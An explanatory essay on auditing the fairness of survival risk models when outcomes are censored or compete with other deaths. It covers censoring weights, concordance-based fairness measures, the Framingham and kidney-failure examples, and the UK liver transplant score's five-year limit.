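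*Reduction techniques for survival analysis* describes the usual procedure. Researchers first estimate G, the probability that a person is still in the records at a given time, using a Kaplan-Meier curve that treats leaving the records as the event. They then calculate each person's weight and train an ordinary yes-or-no classifier on the weighted data. In an audit, they finish by computing the fairness measure from weighted counts.

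In group B, 900 people are event-free at the end of year five and 540 of them stay. G is therefore 1 up to that point and 540/900 = 0.6 afterwards. The 100 people with early events each count once. Each of the 540 who stay counts 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 times, once for themselves and another two-thirds for the people who left.

| Group B | Observed | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in years one to five | 100 | 1 | 100 |
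| Events in years six to ten | 60 | 1/0.6 | 100 |
| Non-events | 480 | 1/0.6 | 800 |
| Flagged, early event | 70 | 1 | 70 |
| Flagged, late event | 42 | 1/0.6 | 70 |
| Flagged, no event | 96 | 1/0.6 | 160 |

The weights restore the 200 events and 800 non-events, and the positive predictive value is 140/300, or 46.7%, as in group A. The weights also correct the true positive rate when the model catches 90% of early events and 50% of late ones. Dropping the leavers gave 75%, while weighting gives the correct rate of (90 + 30/0.6)/200, or 70%.

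### When sicker people leave more often

The calculation works because people in group B leave regardless of their risk. The systematic review *Methodologies for the Emulation of Biomarker-Guided Trials Using Observational Data* lists the method's general assumptions. Among people with the same recorded characteristics, those who leave must be comparable to those who stay, with no unrecorded factor that affects both leaving and the outcome. Everyone must have some chance of staying, and the researchers' model of who leaves must be correct.

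Even when leaving depends on risk, the auditor can correct for it if the records show the reason. Suppose that after year five 50% of the flagged people in B leave but only 30% of the others, perhaps because some patients who are warned about their risk move to a clinic outside the insurer's network. If the auditor gives everyone who stays the same weight, the positive predictive value is 50.1%. With separate weights for flagged and unflagged people, it is 46.7% again.

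Informative censoring is harder to deal with, because it remains after the auditor adjusts for the recorded characteristics. In every case in the table below, 360 people leave group B, so the weight is 1/0.6. The cases differ only in how many of those people would have had an event in years six to ten.

| Who leaves | Future events among the leavers | Non-events among the leavers | Weighted event rate | Weighted positive predictive value |
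|---|---|---|---|---|
| People at random | 40 of 100 | 320 of 800 | 20% | 46.7% |
| Sicker people more often | 70 of 100 | 290 of 800 | 15% | 38.2% |
| Healthier people more often | 10 of 100 | 350 of 800 | 25% | 53.8% |

If sicker people leave more often, flags appear 8.5 percentage points less reliable in B than in A, an error almost as large as the one from counting all leavers as event-free. Dropping the leavers would give 91/193, or 47.2%. This is nearly right because dropping leavers usually exaggerates the event rate, which here happens to offset the loss of sick people. The auditor cannot tell which row applies, because an event rate of 15% could mean either that sick people left or that group B is healthier than A.

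Very large weights can also make results less certain, even if all the assumptions hold. If only 2% of people with some set of characteristics keep the same insurance for ten years, each of them counts as 50 people, and one heart attack among them adds 50 events to the total. Results therefore tend to be less certain for a group with less stable insurance.

### Ten-year risk in insurance records

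Researchers tried to make heart risk models fairer before anyone had established whether this would help patients. *Creating Fair Models of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk* (2018) trained a model on health records and narrowed the differences in false positive and false negative rates between groups, but called for research into the trade-offs of such constraints for clinical decisions. Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022) investigated these trade-offs in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, using censoring weights throughout.

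The study used American insurance claims from 2007 to 2019. For each patient aged 40 to 75 with no history of cardiovascular disease or statin use, it selected one visit at random from those that had at least a year of earlier records and took place by the end of 2008, which left room for ten years of follow-up. A heart attack, a stroke or a death from coronary heart disease counted as an event. Observation stopped if the patient left the insurance, started a statin or died of something else (a competing risk, which the study treated like any other departure). A neural network estimated each patient's chance of remaining under observation from the same information that the risk models used. The study used weights based on these estimates to both train and evaluate the risk models.

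Pfohl and colleagues compared ordinary training on everyone's data with several alternatives:

- a separate model for each group
- penalties for differences between groups in ranking accuracy or average prediction error
- training that concentrates on whichever group the model currently serves worst
- penalties for unequal true and false positive rates

The groups were based on race and ethnicity, sex, combinations of these, and conditions such as diabetes and kidney disease.

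To judge whether a model would help patients, they used net benefit, which subtracts the harms of treatment from its benefits. They assumed that a statin lowers everyone's ten-year risk by the same proportion r, which they set at 27.5%. Let s be the share of people treated and τ the risk at which benefit and harm balance. Their formula for net benefit then simplifies to

NB = r × s × (PPV − τ)

For group A in the example, with τ = 20%, this gives 0.275 × 0.30 × (0.467 − 0.20) = 0.022, which is equivalent to preventing 22 events per 1,000 people without any harm. For group B, the same model would score 30 per 1,000 if the auditor dropped the leavers and 14 if the auditor counted them as event-free. Net benefit depends on positive predictive value, so it is as sensitive to missing outcomes as the fairness measures are.

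The formula also explains why Pfohl and colleagues favour calibration. Treating someone adds to net benefit whenever their actual risk is above τ, whatever group they belong to. If a model is calibrated in every group, the same cut-off is best for every group. Groups with more high-risk members will then have higher true and false positive rates, and making those rates equal means treating some people below τ or leaving some people above it untreated.

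The results largely agreed with this argument. Ordinary training on everyone usually ranked patients best within every group, and the penalties and worst-group methods typically ranked them substantially worse. Some alternatives improved calibration for some groups, which slightly increased net benefit at the guideline cut-offs of the time, 7.5% and 20%. But with cut-offs adjusted for each model's miscalibration, no method beat ordinary training for any group.

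In the ordinary model, true and false positive rates were highest for Black patients and lowest for Asian patients. A strong penalty on unequal error rates almost removed these differences. It did so by moving everyone's risk estimate towards the average, which overstated low risks and understated high ones, and net benefit fell in every group. A weak penalty did little harm and improved calibration, because the ordinary model had overestimated risk somewhat. Adjusting the cut-offs recovered most of the net benefit lost under the strong penalty, but the differences in error rates returned and were sometimes larger than before.

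All of this depends on the weights, and the statin rule makes them especially hard to get right. Stopping observation at the first prescription makes sense for estimating risk without treatment, since the drug may prevent the event. But doctors prescribe statins to people they consider at risk. As *Prediction meets causal inference* (2020) explains, weighting then requires that, given the recorded characteristics, starting treatment is unrelated to future untreated risk. If doctors respond to new measurements, the weights must account for them. Pfohl and colleagues used only information from before the chosen visit. If a cholesterol test in year three led to a prescription, the weights could not account for the test result, and the remaining patients would look healthier than the full group. If doctors prescribed statins more readily in one group, the error would also differ between groups.

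This is a bigger problem for the calibration figures than for the comparison of methods, because every method used the same weights. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge other limits to the case for calibration. It assumes that the records capture heart attacks and strokes equally well in every group, that people at the same risk benefit equally from treatment whatever their group, and that nobody has to ration treatment. A model can also be calibrated for a group and still predict poorly for it, for instance by giving every member the group's average risk.

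*A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) suggests that missing outcomes are not the only cause of the conflict between equal error rates and patient benefit. It examines a calculator for urinary tract infections in young children, a condition that doctors can confirm quickly. After the calculator's developers removed race and added two other predictors, the gap in true positive rates between Black and other children narrowed significantly. The gap in expected utility, a score for how well the resulting decisions turn out, fell from 0.015 to 0.007, which was not statistically significant. Anderson and colleagues conclude that fairness in outcomes did not improve, but with about 300 children they could easily have missed a real improvement.

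### Comparing rankings

An auditor can also avoid yes-or-no outcomes by using the concordance index, the share of pairs of people whom the model ranks in the right order. In symbols, it is

C = P(Rᵢ > Rⱼ | Tᵢ < Tⱼ)

A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

Zhang and Weiss, in *Fair Decision-making Under Uncertainty* (2021), turned this into a fairness measure called concordance imparity. If F(g) is the share of correctly ordered pairs that involve a member of group g, concordance imparity is the largest difference between any two groups:

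max |F(g) − F(g′)|

In one of Zhang and Weiss's tests, on the COMPAS data, a standard survival model ordered 54.8% of pairs correctly for African American defendants and 80.1% for other defendants, an imparity of 25.3 percentage points.

There is evidence that differences in concordance pick up some kinds of bias. Sonabend and colleagues damaged the data on one group in 29 datasets, either by scrambling its members' characteristics or by removing many of its members. The more they damaged the data, the larger the gap in the concordance index became. One of two calibration measures also responded to both kinds of damage, but the other did not respond reliably. These experiments tested whether a measure detects that a model has less information about one group, but not whether it detects that a model ranks one group as a whole too high or too low.

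That is the purpose of the group-conditional concordance index, or xCI, which Wang and colleagues introduced in June 2026. It keeps track of which group the person with the earlier event belongs to:

xCI(a, b) = P(Rᵢ > Rⱼ | Tᵢ < Tⱼ, i in group a, j in group b)

If a and b are the same group, xCI(a, b) is the ordinary concordance index within that group. If they differ, xCI(a, b) is how often the model ranks a pair correctly when the member of a has the event first, and xCI(b, a) is how often it does so when the member of b has the event first. The overall concordance index is a weighted average of all these values, so it can be good even when one of them is poor.

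Missing outcomes affect xCI too. A pair counts only if both people are still under observation when the first event happens, so Wang and colleagues weight each pair by one over the product of their chances of remaining. For an event in year seven, a pair with one member of A and one of B would count 1/(1 × 0.6) = 1.67 times, and a pair within B would count 1/(0.6 × 0.6) = 2.78 times. The method assumes that, within each group, leaving is unrelated to event times and predicted risks. It would give wrong results if flagged people left more often, although more detailed weights could correct for that.

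Wang and colleagues applied the measure to ten-year stroke risk in three combined American heart studies and to PREVENT in about 20,000 patients selected from a database of health records. The first and second groups in the table are Black and white participants for stroke, and men and women for PREVENT.

| Model | Within first group | Within second group | First group's member has the event first | Second group's member has the event first |
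|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke, Cox model | 0.718 | 0.754 | 0.835 | 0.622 |
| Stroke, random survival forest | 0.705 | 0.745 | 0.829 | 0.602 |
| Stroke, accelerated failure time model | 0.655 | 0.669 | 0.746 | 0.570 |
| PREVENT, all cardiovascular disease | 0.745 | 0.825 | 0.815 | 0.755 |
| PREVENT, heart attack and stroke | 0.698 | 0.801 | 0.792 | 0.700 |
| PREVENT, heart failure | 0.823 | 0.861 | 0.862 | 0.823 |

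The Cox model, a standard method for predicting when events happen, ranks stroke risk almost equally well within each racial group. In pairs of one Black and one white participant, its ranking is right 83.5% of the time when the Black participant has the stroke first, but only 62.2% of the time when the white participant does. Wang and colleagues consider this undesirable because the model's accuracy depends on which group the person at higher risk belongs to. PREVENT ranks women against other women more accurately than men against other men, but in pairs of one woman and one man, it is more accurate when the man has the event first. If doctors used it to ration preventive care, they would wrongly place women behind men more often than the reverse. The gaps in these mixed pairs are fairly small, so Wang and colleagues do not consider the disparity substantial.

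### True risks can produce the same gap

Before interpreting such a gap as unfairness, it helps to check how a model that gives everyone their true ten-year risk would score. Suppose group H has 500 people with a 30% risk and 500 with a 10% risk, while group L has 500 with a 15% risk and 500 with a 5% risk. Then 200 people in H and 100 in L have the event. For simplicity, we count only pairs in which one person has the event and the other does not.

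When the member of H has the event, there are 200 × 900 = 180,000 pairs. The model ranks the pair correctly in all 150 × 900 = 135,000 cases where that person had a 30% risk. Where they had a 10% risk, it ranks the pair correctly only if the member of L had a 5% risk, which happens in 50 × 475 = 23,750 pairs. It therefore ranks 158,750 pairs correctly, or 88%. When the member of L has the event, there are 100 × 800 = 80,000 pairs. The model ranks the pair correctly only if that person had a 15% risk and the member of H had a 10% risk, which happens in 75 × 450 = 33,750 pairs, or 42%.

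The true risks produce a gap of 46 points. Within the groups, the model scores 66% and 64%, with ties counting as half. Halving every estimate in H would narrow the gap to 2 points by changing the figures across groups to 64% and 66%. But people in H with a 30% risk would then be told it was 15%, and a doctor might not treat them.

Concordance imparity barely reflects any of this, because each cross-group pair counts towards both groups' scores. With the true risks, H scores 69.4% and L scores 69.9%. Zhang and Weiss define the measure by comparing each person with everyone else, although Wang and colleagues describe it as a comparison of accuracy within groups.

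A short calculation shows how large a difference in event rates would account for the published stroke gap. Suppose the model gives true risks, the event is rare, and the logarithm of risk follows a bell curve in each group, with standard deviations s_a and s_b. People at higher risk are more likely to have the event, which moves the bell curve for those who have it up by s_a² in group a. If δ is the difference between the groups' average log risks and Φ the standard normal distribution function, then

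xCI(a, a) = Φ(s_a/√2)

xCI(a, b) = Φ((δ + s_a²)/√(s_a² + s_b²))

The Cox model's within-group results of 0.718 and 0.754 imply standard deviations of about 0.82 and 0.97. If strokes were 1.5 times as common among Black participants as among white participants, the formula would give cross-group results of 0.830 and 0.624, compared with the reported 0.835 and 0.622. For PREVENT's estimates of all cardiovascular disease, if the rate were 1.2 times as high in men as in women, the formula would give 0.822 and 0.757, compared with the reported 0.815 and 0.755.

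The match shows that even a model with no flaws could produce these gaps if the groups' event rates differ by plausible amounts. It does not prove that these models give true risks, and the bell curves are only an approximation. To find out whether a model exaggerates the difference between groups, an auditor would have to check calibration in each group, which again requires outcomes or weights.

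The same question applies to a proposed remedy, removing sex as an input. When Wang and colleagues predicted deaths among 7,874 older residents of a Minnesota county, a Cox model that included sex scored 0.805 when a man died before a woman and 0.426 when a woman died before a man. Removing sex nearly closed the gap, with scores of 0.641 and 0.628, and hardly changed accuracy within each sex. But if men died sooner than women with the same age and test results, the model without sex underestimates men's risk and overestimates women's.

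Wang and colleagues know that their measure can conflict with calibration, but they defend it using the ideas of the philosopher John Rawls. They argue that people with similar medical needs should have a similar chance of being prioritized correctly, whatever their group. When a model ranks people by true risk, members of L who will have the event lose out, because they usually rank behind people in H who will stay healthy. But treating people in order of true risk prevents the most events if treatment lowers everyone's risk by the same proportion. A gap in xCI shows which group loses out under that policy, but it doesn't establish whether the policy is unfair.

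### Survival models trained to be fairer

Zhang and Weiss built fairness into a model that predicts the time to an event. They adapted the random survival forest, which combines many decision trees, so that each tree favours splits with low concordance imparity, the gap in concordance between groups. On the COMPAS data, concordance rose from 54.8% to 68.9% for African American defendants and fell from 80.1% to 78.5% for other defendants. Imparity therefore dropped from 25.3 to 9.6 percentage points, though part of that drop is to be expected because the forest was trained to reduce the same measure used to evaluate it.

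Another approach penalizes a model when groups have different average predicted risks. The penalty does not use outcomes, which makes it attractive when they are missing. Hu and Chen (2024), in *Fairness in Survival Analysis with Distributionally Robust Optimization*, object to it because it ignores outcomes, since older and younger patients, for instance, should usually have different predicted risks. They instead train a model to reduce the highest average error in any sufficiently large part of the population, without naming the groups in advance. On three datasets, their models often did better on fairness measures than earlier methods did, with some loss of accuracy compared with ordinary training.

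Do, Ranganath and colleagues (2026) tested such methods in *Mitigating Disparities in Prostate Cancer Survival Prediction Through Fairness‐Aware Machine Learning Models*. They predicted survival after surgery for 418,968 American men with prostate cancer, comparing an ordinary neural-network version of the Cox model with one that penalized differences in average predicted risk and one that concentrated on the worst-served racial group.

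For Black patients, concordance with patients of other races rose from 0.678 to 0.692 with the penalty and to 0.696 with worst-group training. For white patients, it fell from 0.699 to 0.689 and 0.693 respectively. Worst-group training put about two more pairs in every hundred in the right order for Black patients. Unlike xCI, this index pools pairs in which the Black patient died first with pairs in which the other patient did, so it cannot show whether the models order one kind of pair more accurately than the other. Do and colleagues also divided patients into risk categories. In the ordinary model's high-risk category, Black patients had worse survival than the others, a sign that the model had underestimated their risk. The difference was no longer significant with either fairer model.

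The predicted probabilities are much less encouraging. Do and colleagues measured the average distance between predicted and observed survival probabilities, where 0 is perfect:

| Patients | Ordinary model | Penalty on average risk | Worst-group training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.437 | 0.437 | 0.427 |
| White | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.439 |
| Black | 0.518 | 0.468 | 0.299 |
| Hispanic | 0.385 | 0.490 | 0.345 |
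| Asian | 0.363 | 0.431 | 0.413 |
| Other | 0.379 | 0.441 | 0.293 |

Worst-group training greatly improved the figure for Black patients, while the penalty made it worse for Hispanic, Asian and other patients. Overall calibration was similar across the models, as Do and colleagues say, but by their definition an overall value of 0.437 means that predictions were off by about 44 percentage points on average. Their other accuracy measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, so lower is better. All three models scored about 0.29, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by predicting a 50% chance of survival for every patient at every point in time.

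## Deaths from other causes in the Framingham heart data

In their study of insurance records, Pfohl and colleagues stopped following patients who died of cancer in the same way as patients who changed insurer. A patient who changes insurer in year four may still have a heart attack in year seven, which the old insurer would not know about. But if a patient dies of cancer in year four without having had a heart attack, we already know they will not have one within ten years. Death from another cause is a competing risk, and an analyst who treats it as right censoring treats that ten-year outcome as unknown.

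Livingstone, Morales and colleagues (2022) explain in *Effect of competing mortality risks on predictive performance* that standard methods assume people who drop out have the same later risk as people who stay. They write that this may be reasonable when someone moves but is clearly false when someone dies.

The mistake is common partly because standard survival models require only whether each person had the event and when it happened or observation stopped. Framingham Heart Study's *Longitudinal Data Documentation* (2021) describes a widely available file in this format. For people who never had a given event, the file gives one date, which may be the end of the study, the last contact or the person's death. An analyst who uses that date unchanged censors people at death without having decided to. Testing often fails to expose the problem because, as *Using the kidney failure risk equation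 to predict end-stage kidney disease* points out, researchers typically validate a model under the assumptions they used to build it.

### Cumulative incidence

Let T be the time at which a person would have a heart attack if nothing else killed them first, and V the time at which they would die of something else. The cumulative incidence function is the probability of having a heart attack by time t, with no competing event before it:

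F(t) = P(T ≤ t and T < V)

Censoring the dead instead gives an estimate of P(T ≤ t), the risk in a world where people die of nothing else.

To estimate cumulative incidence from records, researchers use the Aalen-Johansen estimator, which *Using temporal recalibration to improve the calibration of risk prediction models* gives as a sum over successive times j:

F(t) = Σ S(j − 1) × d(j)/n(j)

Here d(j) is the number of people who have a heart attack at time j, n(j) is the number still under observation, and S(j − 1) is the estimated share who, by time j − 1, have neither had a heart attack nor died of another cause. The Kaplan-Meier method can be written as the same sum, except that deaths from other causes do not reduce S.

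In group B of the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 people had the event in the first five years, 360 then left, and 60 of the remaining 540 had the event later. Suppose that the 360 had died of other causes. Treating each five-year period as one step, the two methods give:

Cumulative incidence: 1 × 100/1,000 + 0.54 × 60/540 = 16%

Kaplan-Meier: 1 × 100/1,000 + 0.90 × 60/540 = 20%

The Kaplan-Meier figure includes 40 heart attacks among the 360 people who died. If those people had only moved away, the 40 heart attacks would have happened without being recorded, and counting all 360 as event-free would be wrong. Because they died, the heart attacks never happened, so counting them as event-free is right and the correct positive predictive value is 37.3%. Censoring weights that treated the deaths as departures would give 46.7%.

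Over long periods, the error can produce impossible results. *Accounting for the Competing Risk of Death to Predict Kidney Failure* used Kaplan-Meier curves to estimate the risks of kidney failure and of death in people with severe kidney disease. The two estimates added up to more than 100% before year eight in one set of patients and before year six in another.

### The size of the overestimate

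Jeanselme, Tom and Barrett (2025) derived a simple expression for the error:

[P(T ≤ t) − F(t)] / P(T ≤ t) = P(V < T | T ≤ t)

The proof starts with the people who would have a heart attack by time t if nothing else killed them. Some of them have it, and the rest die of something else first. Cumulative incidence counts only those who have it, so the overestimate, as a share of the inflated risk, is the proportion of all these people who die of something else first. In group B, this is 40 out of 200, or 20%.

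Censoring deaths from other causes can produce different errors in two groups. Suppose that in each of two groups, one older and one younger, 200 of every 1,000 people would have a heart attack within ten years if nothing else killed them first. Other causes kill 50 of those 200 people first in the older group and 20 in the younger group. That leaves 150 heart attacks in the older group and 180 in the younger group, so the true ten-year risks are 15% and 18%. An analyst who censors the deaths gets 20% for both groups, which is five percentage points too high for the older group and two too high for the younger one.

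*Standard and competing risk analysis of the effect of albuminuria* gives a real example from people with type 2 diabetes. Patients with albuminuria (raised protein in the urine) had a nine-year risk of cardiovascular death of 21.8% by Kaplan-Meier and 18.5% by cumulative incidence. For patients without it, the figures were 11.1% and 10.2%. Censoring deaths from other causes, as Kaplan-Meier does, widened the gap between the groups from 8.3 to 10.7 percentage points.

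The expression assumes that heart attacks and other deaths are independent, at least among people with the same recorded characteristics. Otherwise, Kaplan-Meier does not recover P(T ≤ t). Independence is doubtful if, for example, the records omit smoking, which causes both heart disease and cancer. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* calls the assumption untestable, because nobody can observe when a person who has died would have had the other event. Without independence, the Kaplan-Meier figure is still higher than the cumulative incidence in an example like group B, but the difference no longer has the simple meaning that Jeanselme and colleagues give it.

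The researchers checked the result on 25 simulated datasets of 30,000 people each, where they knew the true risks and the assumption held. The overestimates closely matched the theory, particularly at longer horizons. Flexible neural networks made the same error as simpler models when the researchers censored competing events.

### The wrong observed rate

An auditor checks calibration by comparing predicted risks with the observed rate, but that rate must be estimated when some people leave early. If the auditor mistakenly censors deaths from other causes when estimating it, the audit can approve a model that makes the same mistake. *Validation of prediction models in presence of competing risks* (van Geloven, Giardiello and colleagues, 2022) recommends estimating the observed rate with the Aalen-Johansen method and dividing it by the average predicted risk. A ratio of 1 means the predictions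 are right on average, and a ratio below 1 means they are too high.

In the older and younger groups, a model that censors deaths predicts 20% for everyone, while a correct model predicts 15% and 18%. The ratios depend on how the auditor estimates the observed rate:

| Model | Observed rate | Older group | Younger group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censors deaths | Deaths censored | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Censors deaths | Deaths counted | 0.75 | 0.90 |
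| Counts deaths | Deaths censored | 1.33 | 1.11 |
| Counts deaths | Deaths counted | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An auditor who censors deaths approves the wrong model and reports that the correct one underestimates risk, especially in the older group.

According to van Geloven and colleagues, an internationally recommended model overestimated the five-year risk of kidney failure in patients with advanced kidney disease by 10 percentage points on average, and by 37 points in the highest-risk group. Earlier validations missed the problem because they ignored deaths. *The Effect of Age on Performance of the Kidney Failure Risk Equation* shows that the overestimate from censoring deaths increases with age.

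Livingstone and colleagues applied both methods to QFracture, a British tool that predicts broken bones over ten years, using the records of 5.4 million people. The tool appeared to underestimate risk at almost every age and risk level when they censored deaths, but when they counted deaths, it considerably overestimated risk in most men aged 85 to 99 and in women of that age with higher predicted risks. Among people in their nineties, deaths from causes other than fractures were four times as common as major fractures in women and almost ten times as common in men.

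QFracture's developers had also not used hospital records to find fractures, so the tool underestimated risk in general. In older people, this partly hid the overestimate caused by ignoring deaths. Even after counting deaths correctly in their audit, Livingstone and colleagues had to assume that patients who left their doctor's practice had the same fracture risk as those who stayed. That assumption is doubtful for older people who leave to move into a nursing home.

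### The Framingham results

Jeanselme and colleagues also analysed 4,434 participants in the Framingham study. Among those aged 50 or over at the start, 25.6% died of other causes without first having cardiovascular disease, compared with 11.0% of younger participants. These percentages cover the whole follow-up, not just ten years. The follow-up was probably 24 years, because the numbers of men and women match the file described in the Framingham documentation, whose participants were first examined in about 1956 and followed for that long.

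The researchers trained two versions of several models, one that counted deaths from other causes as competing events and one that censored them. They compared age groups using their most accurate model, a neural network called Neural Fine-Gray. They measured error with a version of the Brier score and described the differences as changes in calibration, although the score also depends on how well a model separates people at high risk from those at low risk.

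The table gives standard deviations in brackets, from five rounds of testing on different patients. Negative changes mean that counting deaths reduced the error or the gap:

| | One year | Five years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error for all patients, deaths censored | 0.032 (0.007) | 0.044 (0.003) | 0.077 (0.008) |
| Error for all patients, deaths counted | 0.019 (0.004) | 0.042 (0.003) | 0.077 (0.007) |
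| Change in error, aged 50 or over | −0.022 (0.011) | −0.004 (0.004) | −0.001 (0.003) |
| Change in gap between age groups | −0.017 (0.009) | −0.002 (0.004) | −0.001 (0.002) |

For younger patients, the five-year change was −0.001, with a standard deviation of 0.002. Jeanselme and colleagues see a consistent reduction in the gap between age groups. The direction is consistent, but no change at five or ten years is larger than its standard deviation, so these results are within the noise. Earlier slides by Jeanselme (2023) have a similar problem. The largest improvement, among people over 60, is 0.022, with a standard deviation of 0.018.

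Only the one-year changes stand out, at about twice their standard deviations, and deaths from other causes probably don't explain them. Such deaths made up about 6% of first events within one year and 31% within ten, so correcting for them should matter more at ten years. The two versions of the network may have fitted early events differently. Another neural network, DeSurv, had a slightly larger one-year error with deaths counted than with deaths censored (0.029 against 0.026).

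The weak ten-year result does not refute the theory, because errors of the expected size barely change the Brier score. Overestimating everyone's risk by five percentage points, as in the older group above, adds only 0.05², or 0.0025, to the score, which is less than the standard deviation of the ten-year change among older patients. A more direct test would compare each age group's average predicted risk with the share who had cardiovascular disease within ten years. This would be easy here, since Jeanselme and colleagues report no censoring before the end of the study.

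They also examined who would receive treatment if doctors offered it to everyone over 40 with a ten-year risk of at least 10%. Counting deaths from other causes instead of censoring them spared 1.8% of people (at most about 80) unnecessary treatment, but another 0.2% (at most about 9) who did develop cardiovascular disease went untreated. Censoring deaths led to 3.5 times as much extra unnecessary treatment for men as for women, but the researchers give no margin of error for this ratio.

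According to its documentation, the Framingham file was altered to protect participants' identities and is "inappropriate for publication purposes". The file also includes 194 people who already had coronary heart disease at the first examination. Jeanselme and colleagues appear to have kept them in, since the totals match. A tool for preventing first heart attacks would normally exclude them.

### Which risk should decide who gets treatment

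Suppose doctors offer statins to anyone whose ten-year risk is above 16%. The older group in the example qualifies if doctors estimate its risk at 20%, but not if they use its true cumulative incidence of 15%. The younger group qualifies either way. Both groups would have the same number of heart attacks if nothing else killed them, so the older group fails to qualify at 15% only because its members are more likely to die of something else.

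The case for using cumulative incidence is that a statin cannot prevent a heart attack in a patient who dies of cancer first, but that patient still has to take the pills and may suffer side effects. In *Predictive performance of a competing risk cardiovascular prediction tool CRISK*, Livingstone, Guthrie and colleagues (2022) built heart risk models that account for deaths from other causes and compared them with QRISK3, the British tool, which does not. At a 10% risk cut-off, 14.8% of women would be recommended treatment under their preferred model, compared with 16.1% under QRISK3. Assuming that statins reduce everyone's risk by a quarter, doctors would need to treat 34.2 women to prevent one cardiovascular event, down from 36.1.

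The women whom only the new model selected were younger on average than those whom only QRISK3 selected (58 against 63) and more likely to smoke (40% against 20%). For men, the improvement at the same cut-off was smaller, from 38.8 to 38.1, and at a 20% cut-off the new model did slightly worse. Livingstone and colleagues tested the new model on patients from the database they had used to build it, which may have favoured it over QRISK3.

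Suppose people in a poor neighbourhood die of cancer more often than people in a rich one because doctors diagnose it late. Using cumulative incidence would then give them less heart treatment because their cancer care is worse. This is harder to justify than giving older people less priority when they have less to gain, which may seem acceptable. The risk without other deaths avoids this problem, and it is also closer to what a researcher wants to know when comparing how much heart disease two groups have. *Understanding the Impact of Competing Events on Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation* (2023) similarly distinguishes between a treatment's effect on an outcome in the real world and its effect if competing events were eliminated.

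Nobody lives in a world without other causes of death, and estimating risk in that world requires the untestable independence assumption. Cumulative incidence is more useful to a patient deciding whether to take a statin for ten years, because it describes what the drug could prevent. But it is not enough for comparing groups. A model that predicts 15% for the poor neighbourhood and 18% for the rich one can be perfectly calibrated in both. To see why the poor neighbourhood gets less treatment, the auditor must also compare deaths from other causes.

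## The five-year limit in the UK liver transplant score

Counting deaths from other causes can lower older people's priority for heart treatment, because they have fewer years left in which to benefit. The UK's score for allocating donated livers tends to lower younger people's priority instead. It estimates how much life a transplant would add, but only over the first five years, and young patients would get most of their benefit after that.

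### How the score ranks patients

Until 2018, as Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, describe, livers went to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its own patients according to need. Doctors measured need with UKELD (the UK model for end-stage liver disease), a fairly simple formula based on blood tests. In March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body responsible for organ donation, replaced this with a national list and the Transplant Benefit Score. When a liver becomes available, a computer calculates a score for every patient of a suitable blood group and weight. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer, and if the surgeons decline it, the offer passes to the next patient. The calculation uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according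 to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*

The score applies only to livers from donors who died of brain death. Transplant centres choose who receives livers from donors whose hearts had stopped. Patients whose main problem does not show up in blood tests, such as unbearable itching, are on a separate pathway. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (October 2025) counts 2,389 transplants of livers that centres accepted for patients ranked by the score, about 36% of the 6,623 liver transplants in the review period.

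NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a methods paper from November 2021, defines the score as the difference between two estimates of five-year survival. One model estimates survival after a transplant with the liver on offer, and the other estimates survival on the waiting list. If A(t) is the probability of being alive t years after the transplant and B(t) the probability of surviving t years on the list without one, the score is

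∫₀⁵ A(t) dt − ∫₀⁵ B(t) dt

Each integral is the average time a patient would live during the next five years, so neither can exceed five years, or 1,826 days. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues at one point describe the quantity as the chance of surviving five years, but published scores are in days and often exceed 1,000. The list model counts removal from the list because of worsening health as a death.

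Narayanan and colleagues quote the developers as saying they stopped at five years because such data "were readily available" and longer follow-up was not. The dates support this explanation. The original transplant model used data extracted in July 2014 on operations from 2006 to 2012, so only patients who had their transplant before July 2009 could have five full years of follow-up, and nobody could have ten. When the statisticians extracted data for a revised model in April 2021, the earliest patients had been followed for up to fifteen years, but the revised model kept the five-year limit.

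### Why the limit favours older patients

Suppose a younger patient would live an average of 4.0 of the next five years without a transplant and 4.5 with one, while an older patient would live 2.5 without and 4.5 with. Over the rest of their lives, the younger patient would live 6 years without a transplant and 30 with one, and the older patient 3 without and 10 with.

| | Younger patient | Older patient |
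|---|---|---|
| Years lived out of the next five, without a transplant | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Years lived out of the next five, with a transplant | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Gain within five years | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gain over a lifetime | 24 | 7 |

The older patient gets the liver, although the younger one would gain more than three times as many years. The score counts 29% of the older patient's lifetime gain but only 2% of the younger patient's. A young person who can survive a few years of illness gains little within the five-year limit, even if a transplant would add decades of life.

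An auditor who compared the predictions with five-year survival would find nothing wrong. Younger patients on the list would live 4.0 of the next five years, as predicted, and older patients 2.5. Both models could be perfectly calibrated in both age groups. Like the score, the audit would ignore survival after year five. The recorded or estimated event rates were wrong in the COMPAS and Framingham data, but here every number can be right. The ranking can still conflict with the aim of adding the most life, because five-year survival is a worse proxy for lifetime survival in younger patients.

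In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group warned that the limit would understate the years younger patients could gain, in comments that Narayanan and colleagues reproduce. The group also objected that young adults would have to compete with all other adults, whereas children had priority for suitable livers, and that long waits would damage young adults' careers and chances of having a family. Narayanan and colleagues could not establish why the developers had not acted on the warning. They note that even in a 2024 paper, the developers mention the five-year limit without saying that it lowers younger patients' priority.

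### Scores and waits by age

PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient groups, relies on a study by Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024), *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*. The study examined 2,093 people with chronic liver disease who had attended Scotland's liver transplant unit in Edinburgh between 2002 and 2023. Of these, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to join the waiting list, which requires a UKELD score of at least 49. The researchers combined these records with synthetic data, calculated what the Transplant Benefit Score would predict, and compared patients aged 25 to 49 with those aged 60 or over. The medians were:

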